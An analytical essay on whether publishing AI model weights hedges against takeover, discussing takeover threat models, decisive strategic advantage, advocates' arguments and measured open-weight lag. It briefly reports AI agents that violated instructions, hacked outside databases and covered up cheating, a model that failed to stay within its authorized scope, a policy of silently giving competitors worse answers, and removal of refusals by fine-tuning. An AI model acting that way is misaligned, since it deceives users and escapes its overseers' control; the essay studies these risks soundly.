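# Open release of model weights as a hedge against takeover by one system

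## What is released, and what is the release meant to prevent?

Open release of model weights means that an AI developer publishes a trained model as a file that anyone may download and run. Companies do this mostly to win users, and researchers value it because it lets them study the model. Some people also defend it as a hedge against takeover. They argue that if many people hold capable models, no single AI system, company or government can gain power that nobody else can check. Critics answer that open release mainly gives many people dangerous tools, and perhaps uncontrollable agents.

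### What a set of weights is

A language model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that it uses to compute output text from input text. During training, the developer runs data through the model and adjusts the weights a little at a time to improve the outputs, so the finished weights contain whatever the model has learned. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, stresses how resource-intensive training is. Most of the expense is compute, or processing power. Anyone who downloads the finished weights avoids that expense.

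A person with the file and enough hardware can run as many copies of the model as the hardware allows, look inside it while it works, and copy it for others. They can also fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller body of new data to change its behavior. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, notes that fine-tuning takes far less compute than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own records, and someone else might use fine-tuning to remove the model's refusals to help with a cyberattack. Özcan and colleagues say that removing refusals this way takes little money or effort. They also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training through small changes that standard evaluations often failed to flag.

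Releasing weights equalizes only one input to power, and the inputs it leaves unequal matter just as much for the hedge. Nobody can rebuild a model from scratch without its training data and code, or learn from the weights alone how to train a better successor. CSET adds that many users lack the data to fine-tune a model well and the compute to run or experiment with it at scale. A university that downloaded the world's best model on the day of its release would have the same model as the developer, but the developer would still have its research staff, data, data centers and anything it had trained since. If the two came into conflict and the developer could run a million copies to the university's fifty, having the same weights would help the university little.

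### Open weights, open source and access through a service

People often use "open source" loosely for any model they can download. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* distinguishes open weights, which allow others to run a model, from open source, which includes the training data and code and allows others to build a similar one. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, whether or not the rest is public. Meta's Llama 2 is an open-weight model that CSET would not call open source, because its license departs from the established criteria for open-source software. The difference matters for the hedge because an open-weight release mainly passes on the current model, while an open-source release also passes on some of the knowledge needed to make the next one.

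The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Outsiders use the model through a website or an API, which lets their programs send it requests, if at all. The developer can therefore refuse a request, close an account, fix a fault for every user at once, or withdraw the model. Critics of open release rely on these powers, which its defenders fear. In the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI turns rented access into owned infrastructure* (2026), Hrant Kostanyan, who works for the AI company Reflection, wrote that three providers accounted for roughly 88 percent of production API usage among US enterprises.

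This supervision does not extend to downloaded models. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, called for monitoring open models but not for mandatory restrictions. The NTIA observed that users who run a model locally need not share their data with its developer, which is a real benefit in medicine or finance but also makes misuse harder to see. It also noted that large and heavily used models are more likely than small ones to depend on commercial data centers, which affects how well takedown requests and other legal measures work. Release may therefore not put a capable model beyond a government's reach, because the models most able to check a leading system are also the ones a government could most easily find running.

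Other developers can copy some of a model's abilities even if its weights are kept secret. In distillation, a developer trains one model to imitate the outputs of another. Someone with only API access can do this by collecting the model's answers in bulk. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*, fear of distillation is partly why the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models.

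Publication is also permanent. Open-weight models have "no undo button", as Özcan and colleagues put it, because people can keep copying and redistributing the file indefinitely. A developer can forbid certain uses in the license but has little power to enforce the terms. The Chinese military, for example, allegedly used Meta's models although the license explicitly prohibited it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) also starts from the developer's loss of control at publication. Permanence is attractive in a hedge because a company or government on its way to dominance cannot recall the copies either. But a developer who misjudges a model before release cannot correct the mistake afterwards.

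### Decisive strategic advantage and singleton

The vocabulary of takeover comes largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), he asked whether one AI project might get so far ahead of all others that it could dictate the future. He called such a lead a decisive strategic advantage and defined it as a degree of "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*).

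This standard is demanding, and what meets it changes over time. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not suffice today, and that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. A state with nuclear weapons can devastate a rival and still be unable to rule it, because the rival can strike back. Pimpale's *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* takes the early Cold War as the nearest historical case. For some years only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and several hawks urged a preventive war before the Soviet Union caught up. The government never started one, and the opportunity had largely gone once the Soviet Union had bombers and missiles.

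*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) defines a decisive strategic advantage more precisely, as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by one's opponents. To prevent such an advantage, the opponents need at least one move that the leader cannot counter, such as retaliation or a defense that holds. A published model could therefore be weaker than the leader's and still prevent this, provided it keeps such a move available. A nearly equal model could fail if the leader's remaining edge is in the one capability that determines the outcome.

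The usual explanation for how a gap of that size might open is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do that research better. A small lead could then compound. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) disputes that a decisive advantage must follow, and Pimpale thinks such an advantage is less likely if the process takes months or years, because several projects may then advance together. Pimpale also lists reasons why intelligence might turn into military power slowly, including the need for physical experiments and the difficulty of fitting a new weapon into existing forces.

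Bostrom's other term, singleton, describes the world that might result. He defined it in the book as a world order that has "at the global level a single decision-making agency". In an earlier paper, *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) wrote that such an agency could prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic and a superintelligent machine that no other entity could thwart would all qualify.

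A decisive strategic advantage does not always lead to a singleton, because its holder may decline to use it, and a singleton can also form by consent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes both routes to a global government. A country or coalition may become much more powerful than the rest of the world combined, or the major powers may agree on stronger common institutions because they need to manage explosive technological progress. Open release is meant to guard against the coercive route.

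Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, since it could end arms races that independent states cannot. But he worried that "all the eggs are in one basket". When a single state goes wrong today, others may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may leave, and ideas from better-run societies may spread to it. None of this works inside a bad singleton, which might last forever if its surveillance were good enough. Defenders of open weights are, in effect, trying to preserve those outside correctives. Bostrom's caution that trying to prevent a singleton has its own drawbacks and risks in some situations applies to them too.

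### Three kinds of takeover

Writers on the subject often treat three different events as one "takeover", but a release that protects against one of them may do nothing about another.

In a takeover by a misaligned system, the AI acts for itself. A system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend, and it is a rogue agent when it acts in the world outside the control of any person responsible for it. Neither term implies consciousness or free will. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, a sceptical essay, finds little evidence that the OpenAI agents behind the 2026 attack on the model repository Hugging Face acted of their own volition. But it also reports that they violated instructions, hacked into outside databases and covered up cheating, and such conduct is a loss of control whatever its inner causes. Most rogue agents would come nowhere near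 world domination. A takeover would also require a decisive strategic advantage. According to *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, Bostrom saw a particular danger in an AI with that advantage, because the doubts, confusion and coordination problems that may keep a human organization from seizing power may not restrain an AI to the same degree.

To restrain such a system, other people would need their own AI that can detect and resist it, running on machines it does not control. That AI must not share the system's unintended goals either. This last condition is a problem for open release, because copies of a misaligned model all have the same goals, so running more of them does not add independent checks.

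In a takeover by the people who run a leading developer, the AI follows their orders. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the extreme case, in which a single person has access to millions of superintelligent systems that all help in seizing power. Would-be rulers have normally depended on soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse orders or reveal the plan, and obedient machines could replace them. Pimpale distinguishes capabilities that an actor can reveal and still use, as states do with nuclear weapons, from capabilities that work only in secret. A drone swarm hidden by an AI company is the second kind, because the state could neutralize it once it found out. Stopping a developer's leaders therefore depends partly on whether courts, regulators, rivals and employees find out in time. They also need to be able to act without relying on that company's model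 for analysis and cyber defense. Published weights can reduce that reliance, but they do not reveal what the company is doing with a better model that it has not published.

A government may gain control of a leading developer by law, purchase or force. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) considers an American national project that races to superintelligence in pursuit of a decisive strategic advantage. It rejects this strategy, but asks whether cyberattacks would be enough, whether mass persuasion could replace weapons, and whether other countries could retaliate. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* warns that a state with such an advantage could also stop all other AI programs by threats or military engagement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that the state could use AI at home to search vast amounts of data for dissenters.

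The check would have to work both abroad and at home. Other states need to keep a deterrent and the AI that sustains it, which takes data centers and energy as well as weights, whereas a dissident at home may get real use out of a modest model on a private computer. But a government, unlike a company, can forbid publication and seize the chips within its borders. A hedge against a government therefore has to be in place before the government decides to prevent it, and much of it has to be outside that government's territory.

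### What makes a measure a hedge

A hedge has disadvantages in the ordinary case and helps in a bad one. For example, a homeowner whose house never burns down gets nothing back for the fire insurance premiums, but may still have been right to pay them. Assessing the release of model weights as a hedge therefore means weighing how much it would help in a takeover against its disadvantages the rest of the time.

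Let p be the probability of a successful takeover if nobody publishes capable weights, r the share of those takeovers that publication would prevent, L the loss from a takeover, and c the expected loss from misuse, accidents and rogue agents due to publication. If publication leaves everything else unchanged, it does more good than harm when p × r × L is greater than c. With invented figures of 4 percent for p and one quarter for r, publication prevents a takeover in one case out of a hundred, so it does more harm than good if it raises the chance of an equally grave disaster by more than one percentage point.

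Unlike a fire insurance policy, which does not normally make fires more likely, publication might raise p itself, for instance by making developers hurry. In the same example, raising the underlying probability of a takeover attempt that would succeed unopposed from 4 percent to about 5.3 percent would cancel the entire benefit, even if nobody misused the weights. The NTIA argued for counting only marginal risks, meaning those that open weights add to the risks already present from closed models and other existing technology. A criminal who could do the same damage with a closed model or a search engine therefore adds nothing to c.

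All of these quantities depend on which model the developer publishes. Some arguments for the hedge are about releasing the frontier model, the most capable one that any developer has at the time. Most models that developers release are some months behind it. Meta launched Muse Spark as a proprietary model in April 2026 and published an open-weight version about half a year later. The Indian Express' *Meta’s open-weight gambit points to AI’s changing global play* reported that three Chinese open-weight models scored higher than this version on a test of agents' coding ability. The Manhattan Institute wants American laboratories to publish capable models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for antitrust protection when they cooperate on security.

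Delaying release makes it less dangerous, because evaluators and defenders can spend the intervening months using the stronger closed models to find dangers and repair software before everyone has the weights. Delay also makes release a weaker hedge, since the leader keeps its advantage during those months. The NTIA recommended that the US government track this lag, the time between when a capability appears in a leading proprietary model and when it appears in an open one. A six-month lag may be harmless while AI improves slowly, but it may decide whether a takeover succeeds if the leading system has begun to speed up its own development.

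## Who argues that open weights prevent a takeover, and how does the argument run?

OpenAI's founders made the argument in December 2015, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a version of it in August 2026. Between those dates, the proposal changed from sharing research and source code to sharing trained weights, and some of the original reasoning does not apply to weights.

### OpenAI's founding argument

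Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory to counterbalance Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind. Musk was unhappy that Google's Larry Page did not share his fear of the technology. Greenspun's *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* reproduces a biographical account of the dinner in Palo Alto where Musk and Altman settled on the plan. They decided that a large number of independent AI systems would be safer than a few run by big corporations, because competing systems would act as checks and balances on each other. Musk wanted something like Linux, the free operating system that no single company controls.

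In its founding announcement, OpenAI (2015) wrote that AI should be an extension of individual human wills and "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It promised to encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts and code, and to share any patents with the world, but it did not mention weights.

The journalist Steven Levy asked the two men whether an open system would also empower Dr. Evil. Altman answered that most humans are good and together can contain the bad ones, and he expected many AIs to stop the occasional bad actor in the same way. He thought a single AI "a billion times more powerful than anything else" would be much worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or if Dr. Evil got hold of it. The blogger Scott Alexander quotes the exchange in his Slate Star Codex essay *Should AI Be Open?* (2015).

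Altman's answer covers both a misaligned system and a person who seizes control of an obedient one. He argues that good people outnumber bad people, so if everyone's AI is about equally strong, the good side is stronger overall. This fails if one attacker can do more damage than many defenders can prevent, or if the AIs do not do what their owners want. Musk also supported having many AIs, but he hoped they would be tied to individual human will.

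Altman added that anyone could repurpose OpenAI's work without sharing the result, which weakens the plan as a hedge. Although publishing would help everyone, a well-funded rival could have combined everything OpenAI published with its own secret improvements and moved ahead.

### Alexander's objection and OpenAI's private retreat

Alexander published his essay six days after OpenAI's announcement. He asked readers to set aside Dr. Evil and imagine a race between Dr. Good, who will test an AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, and Dr. Amoral, who wants to finish first. Skipping the tests saves time, so Dr. Amoral wins any fair race. The hope had been that the best researchers would understand the danger and join Dr. Good, giving him an advantage. But if Dr. Good publishes his results before he has finished testing, Dr. Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the most careless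 person in the world determines how soon the AI is used.

This objection is serious under two assumptions. The first is what Scott Alexander, writing on Slate Star Codex, calls a hard takeoff, in which AI passes from far below human ability to far above it within something like a month. That would leave no period in which many people had comparable systems that could check each other. The second is that a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, would be difficult to control. Talk of who will "use" one assumes that somebody can. Alexander granted that if progress were slow and control easy, openness would prevent anyone from gaining too much power by having the only AI.

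He also asked which disaster openness was supposed to prevent. If a company's power grew slowly, he argued, the government would notice and step in long before the company could overpower it. If the company's power grew too fast for the government to respond, the world would be in a hard takeoff, where sharing does not help. Openness would therefore be either unnecessary or useless. This argument is weaker than it looks because it assumes that the government is willing to intervene and is not itself seeking domination. It also omits intermediate speeds, such as a company taking a year to become unstoppable, which could be too quick for legislation but still leave rivals time to use a published model.

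*A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Alexander, disputes that there would be a hard takeoff. It argues that the first human-level AI will need computing resources that only a few institutions have, and that it can learn only as fast as its interactions with the world allow. Governments could therefore detect and stop a secret project. This answers Alexander but weakens the founders' argument. If only a few institutions can run such a system, most people could not use it even if it were published, and the check would come from governments instead of from a multitude of AIs.

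The essay soon reached OpenAI. On January 2, 2016, Demis Hassabis, a founder of its competitor DeepMind, sent Musk a link to it and warned that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might increase the risk. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, summarized the hard-takeoff worry for Musk and concluded that as AI came closer, "it will make sense to start being less open". He wrote that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, but that OpenAI did not need to share the science. Musk replied "Yup", copying Altman. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) reprints the correspondence from the court case between Musk and Altman.

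OpenAI (2024) quoted this email during Musk's lawsuit against the company, as proof that he had never expected it to open-source its most advanced systems. The quotation stopped just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Two of the founders had therefore agreed in private that openness would be temporary, three weeks after presenting it to the public as a protection. This makes OpenAI's early statements poor evidence that its founders wanted to publish systems powerful enough to make a takeover possible, though it does not refute the argument itself.

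### Why Alexander now finds open weights less frightening

Alexander returned to the subject in August 2026, in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, and declared himself neutral. He explains the change in a footnote. In OpenAI's early days, he and other critics did not know how much compute and training would matter. They assumed that AI would consist of algorithms that could simply leak, so that anyone who had a published system could be their own frontier laboratory. It turned out that people who download an open-weight model can use it but not improve it. He presumably means that they cannot build a more capable successor, since fine-tuning does change a downloaded model. Dr. Amoral would now need data centers and a research staff, as well as a download, to reach the frontier.

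The main text on Astral Codex Ten gives a second reason. Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open-weight model, and he expects the gap to last. If developers manage to align their closed models, those models will have six months to warn people about a dangerous open one and help them prepare. Alexander worries more about crime, but he expects governments to ban open weights after the first serious disaster, and he would rather wait for that than use political influence to seek a ban now.

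Both reasons also count against the hedge. Someone who can use a model but not improve it cannot overtake a reckless laboratory or keep up with one that is trying to dominate everyone else. The six-month gap, like any delay in release, protects the leader as well as the public. If a ban followed the first disaster, existing copies would survive but would soon be out of date.

Alexander sees a benefit in open weights, but not protection from takeover. Users can own an open-weight model, while they can use a closed one only under the company's rules. He thinks this difference could decide whether people in an AI economy live as free yeomen or corporate serfs.

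### Zuckerberg's balance of power

The fullest recent statement of the argument is Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which Zuckerberg signed on August 10, 2026. In an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any specific risk others were discussing.

Zuckerberg argues that because people want different things, a single superintelligence would have to put some people's values ahead of others' and could not be benevolent to everyone, however well it was engineered. He therefore looks for safety in a balance of power like the one in democratic institutions, where people and organizations with competing interests check each other. He wants as many people and businesses as possible to have AI agents that pursue their users' goals, along with several leading laboratories whose models have different values.

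Two thought experiments support this argument. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even when wrong on the merits. If everyone had one, justice would be fairer than it is today, when one side can often afford much better representation. Similarly, one person with a superintelligence for cybersecurity could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and repair weaknesses, making all systems more secure.

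The lawyer example works partly because a court has a judge and rules that bind both sides. Someone attempting a takeover is trying to escape such rules, and there is no judge to enforce them. The example also assumes that both sides get the same amount of work from their lawyers. Meta plans to offer a free version of its agents and auction additional compute, so a rich litigant and a poor one could use the same model with very unequal results. The cybersecurity example is closer to a takeover, but it assumes that defenders will repair systems faster than attackers can exploit them, which is what the argument needs to show.

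Zuckerberg writes that the most dangerous scenario for keeping humanity in control would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. Even if they did so in the name of safety, he argues, they would be moving toward a single superintelligence that no other system could check. He also concedes that a self-improving system running on a fraction of the world's compute might be more powerful than everyone else's systems combined.

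All this supports wide access more than it supports open weights. Much of the access Zuckerberg describes would come through Meta's own service. He promises a private mode in which even Meta cannot see the user's information, but the user would still depend on Meta to keep the agent running. He commits the company only to releasing "some" open-source models. He also does not want power to be equal everywhere. He thinks police and armed forces should have more compute than the people they guard against, and sometimes better models, and that laboratories should give the government copies of new models before training is complete. Early copies would help officials secure power grids and other critical systems, but they would also give a head start to any government that wanted to dominate its citizens or other countries.

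### Takeover or market competition

Many companies defend open weights for reasons that have little to do with takeover. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a free model that rivaled the best American ones. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 other organizations responded on July 24 with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). By August 3, the copy on Microsoft's website (Microsoft, 2026) listed more than 270 signatories, including Google, Amazon and OpenAI.

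The signatories write mainly about markets. They say that open weights let small firms and universities build on advanced models without training their own, lower prices through competition, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They come closest to discussing takeover when they warn that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure", meaning parts whose breakdown stops a whole system. They add that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. But losing a supplier is a different problem from a takeover. If a hospital's only AI supplier goes offline, a second supplier solves the problem, even if its model could do nothing to stop a hostile AI or its owner from overpowering a country.

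The letter acknowledges that developers lose control of weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it argues that defenders need models comparable to attackers'. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also opposed a ban but doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski worries about power as well as markets. He objects that a handful of companies decide who may work at the frontier and what they may research. The people who run the labs may be thoughtful, he writes, but "good intentions are not a governance system". His example is an Anthropic policy under which the model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training a competing system. Anthropic withdrew the policy after criticism, but Konwinski's complaint is that the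 company thought the decision was its to make.

This argument is about who governs a basic technology, and it would hold even if no one attempted a takeover. Konwinski also rejects "openness at all costs" as the solution. He wants a research commons, a shared institution with public and philanthropic money, top researchers and enough compute to work at the frontier. It would provide much of what people don't get by downloading a model's weights. He expects that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest laboratories, but hopes a smaller budget will lead its researchers to methods the laboratories have overlooked.

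The writer Ramez Naam addresses domination directly by contrasting two visions of a safe future. In the Singleton vision, trustworthy people build one supremely powerful AI and happen to do so before anyone else. Naam's use of "Singleton" is narrower than Bostrom's, which also covers a world government formed by consent. In the Plural vision, almost everyone has access to powerful AI from many sources, and safety comes from the number and independence of the people who hold it. Naam expects accidents and malicious use in the Plural world, but he prefers it because over-concentrated power caused some of the worst catastrophes of the last century, whereas the fear of runaway AI rests largely on thought experiments. He therefore places the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict access.

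History gives good reason to fear concentrated power, but much less reason to think that distributing AI models prevents it, because no earlier technology could act on its own or run as a million copies for whoever owned the most computers. A reader of Naam's essay replied that diversity is not automatically good, and asked him to imagine a diversity of nuclear and biological weapons.

### Who gains from each position

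Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observes that how a company makes money helps predict its view on open weights. Nvidia sells the chips that run AI models, so it gains from every additional model people use. Anthropic, the best-known critic of open weights at the frontier, sells access to closed models and is preparing to go public. Free competitors could reduce its margins. Konwinski co-founded Databricks and Perplexity, both of which signed the July letter. Zuckerberg describes Meta as the company that puts AI in individuals' hands and claims that the balance of power will favor institutions if other laboratories lead, so Meta's commercial success is part of his safety argument.

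OpenAI and Google signed although they sell mostly closed models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may also have signed because it fears a government that decides which models companies can offer. In June the Trump administration had effectively forced two Anthropic models off the market. Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told Forlini that it welcomed the pressure Chinese models put on prices.

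This makes a long list of corporate signatures weak evidence that publication would prevent a takeover, though it doesn't make any of the arguments wrong. The letter the companies signed also does not claim that publication would prevent one.

### The argument in five premises

No single advocate sets out the whole argument. Put together from its several versions, it needs these premises:

1. Published models stay close to the leading system.
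2. The people who hold them have enough compute to matter.
3. When attackers and defenders have equal access to a model, defenders gain more.
4. Many systems in many hands check one another.
5. The danger that uncontrolled copies add is smaller than the danger that publication removes.

The conclusion is that publishing the weights of highly capable models lowers the overall risk. If any one of the five premises is false, this conclusion does not follow, even if the other four are true.

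Suppose that published models are far behind the leader's. Their holders have large data centers, are ready to act together, and would win against an equal opponent. The takeover still succeeds because the leader's system finds ways into their machines that their own models cannot recognize. Now suppose that everyone has the leader's exact model but very little hardware. The leader wins by running far more copies, as in the earlier university example.

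The third premise can be false even if both sides have equal models and ample compute. If a surprise attack can disable the other data centers before anyone responds, equal access favors whoever strikes first. The argument might still hold because of deterrence, since a leader that expects retaliation may not attack, but then "defense" has to include the ability to strike back after an attack.

The fourth premise can be false even when the means of defense exist, if nobody uses them. Each holder may wait for another to take the risk of opposing the leader, or several may accept a share of its power. Their AI systems might also refuse to resist, if the same training gave all of them the same hidden goal. Finally, even if the first four premises are true and publication stops every takeover, one of the many people who downloaded the model might use it to start a catastrophic pandemic. The world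 may then be worse off than if the weights had not been published.

How strongly each premise must hold depends on the others. If defense is far easier than attack, a model well behind the leader's may be enough for defense. If published models are nearly equal to the leader's, their holders may need fewer machines. The first four premises together determine r, the share of takeovers that publication would prevent, and the fifth compares the resulting benefit with the expected harm c.

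An invented example shows how doubts about the premises compound. Suppose each of the first four premises independently has an 80 percent chance of being true, and publication prevents every takeover if all four are true and none otherwise. Then r is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If the chance of a takeover without publication is 4 percent, as in the earlier example, publication removes about 1.6 percentage points of risk. At 50 percent for each premise, r is about 6 percent and the benefit falls to 0.25 percentage points. Multiplying may understate the benefit, because the premises are probably not independent. For example, a holder with plenty of compute can also get better results from a weaker model. Even so, the less certain the first four premises are, the less harm publication has to do to make the fifth false.

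Advocates have defended some premises better than others. Altman supported the fourth by saying that most people are good, and Zuckerberg argues for the third and fourth. On compute, Zuckerberg relies on Meta and other companies to build enough for everyone, which leaves a few companies in control of the hardware. His claims about the first premise are hard to reconcile. He writes that competitors copy innovations within months, which suggests that published models can stay close. But he also calls even a two-month lead incredibly valuable, and if he is right, a published model only a few months behind could still come too late.

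## How far behind the leading system are published models?

Most estimates from 2025 and 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best models on sale. The estimates vary with which abilities researchers test, how strictly they define catching up, and when they measure. But how well open release works as a hedge depends on the gap to the most capable system anyone has, whether or not it is on sale. That gap is probably larger, and outsiders cannot measure it.

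### How Epoch AI measures the lag

The best-known estimates come from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI progress. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many standard tests (benchmarks) into one score per model. Epoch estimates each model's capability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that were given different tests. In October 2025, it found that open-weight models had trailed the leading system by an average of three months since January 2023. The gap was about 7 points on the index, roughly the difference between OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. For January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch found a lag of four months and 8 points.

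To calculate the lag in months, Epoch takes each day of the period, picks the open-weight model with the highest score so far, and finds the latest earlier date on which the leading model was not clearly better. It then averages the number of days between the two dates over the whole period. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates the index many times on randomly resampled test results. The open model counts as having caught up if it beats the leading model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations.

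Epoch's test is lenient. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot AI published on April 20, 2026, scored 151.6. That was higher than GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, but lower than Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old. Because the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 ran from 148 to 159, the test could count it as level with newer models than its score alone would justify. When Epoch required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the average lag rose from four months to six.

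A lag in months shows how long ago the leading system was at a published model's level, and the gap in points shows how much the leader has improved since. The same lag can correspond to different gaps in points at different times. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored about 159 in April 2026, and by November Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If the two editions of the index are comparable, a four-month lag meant a wider gap in capability in the autumn than in the spring.

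### The lag on cyber tasks

Skill at breaking into computers matters more to a takeover than average performance across many subjects, and published models have usually been further behind in that skill. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek, and found that they performed like leading closed models released four to seven months earlier (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, July 2026).

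AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that had never led the field in cyber capabilities. The lag was therefore longer for a sustained attack than for separate skills, though AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

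The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured in 2025. But AISI warned against drawing conclusions about abilities other than cyber. It also said the result could not be used to predict whether later open models would repeat the jumps it had seen in April 2026 in two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Later tests show no further narrowing. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* placed Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a cyber version of Epoch's index. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, had already judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. The Decoder reported that the two institutes jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it better than GLM-5.2 but still far behind the leading American models.

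### The position in December 2026

The newest estimate for general ability is from December 3, 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and measures the lag from the release of the first public closed model with the same score as the leading published model. That published model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. When its weights came out on November 4, it had the same score as Claude Fable 5.1, which was then 64 days old. By December 3 nobody had published the weights of a better model, so the lag had grown to 93 days.

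A release-day estimate measures the lag at its shortest, because the lag then grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better model. Raschka's release-day figures for earlier models are 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no steady trend.

In June, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, extended the trend in scores on Artificial Analysis's main index and found that published models' lag would reach zero on December 3, 2026, the day of Raschka's count. Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, did not trust the result. When he repeated the calculation on 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag stayed just under five months.

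Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes the opposite trend, with Chinese models perhaps falling up to nine months behind, but gives no calculation or source for that figure. It reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's main index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. This large difference is still compatible with Raschka's figure of three months, because Anthropic had just improved on Fable 5.1 and Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests in ways that hurt the Chinese models.

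### What the estimates leave out

All these researchers compare published models with models that outsiders can test, and both Epoch and Raschka acknowledge that developers may have had stronger models earlier. Suppose a developer finishes a model three months before selling it, and a published model matches it three months after it goes on sale. The index would show a lag of three months, although the developer would have had the capability for six.

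Anthropic only ever offered Claude Mythos Preview to selected users. It was one of the two models behind the jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in April. In June, Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* described Fable 5, which was for the public, and Mythos 5, which was for a restricted group. Amazon published Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, on December 1, and by Raschka's count it matched what Fable 5 had reached 175 days earlier. That comparison does not measure how far Ergo is behind Mythos 5.

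OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but shelved it. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. By late November OpenAI had released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* calls highly intelligent but "pretty misaligned". In between, OpenAI had a newer model than any it sold, and no public index could include it. Executives who wanted to seize power could not rely on a model that its own developer cannot keep within bounds. In a takeover by a misaligned system, though, a published model would have to check an internal model of this kind.

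Benchmarks may also understate how far behind open-weight models are. Epoch notes that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, plausibly because their developers work harder to raise public scores. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that they were about seven months behind on Epoch's own test of furniture assembly, in which models have to reason from photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Few developers are likely to have trained their models for that task. Scores are also a weak guide to whether a model is useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, claim that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek-R1, despite the attention it received, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that drove Anthropic's revenue growth.

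Other errors make the gap look larger than it is. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Someone defending against a takeover would have good reason to make that effort. But this correction is small compared with the months that a developer may keep a model to itself.

### Who publishes, and what they hold back

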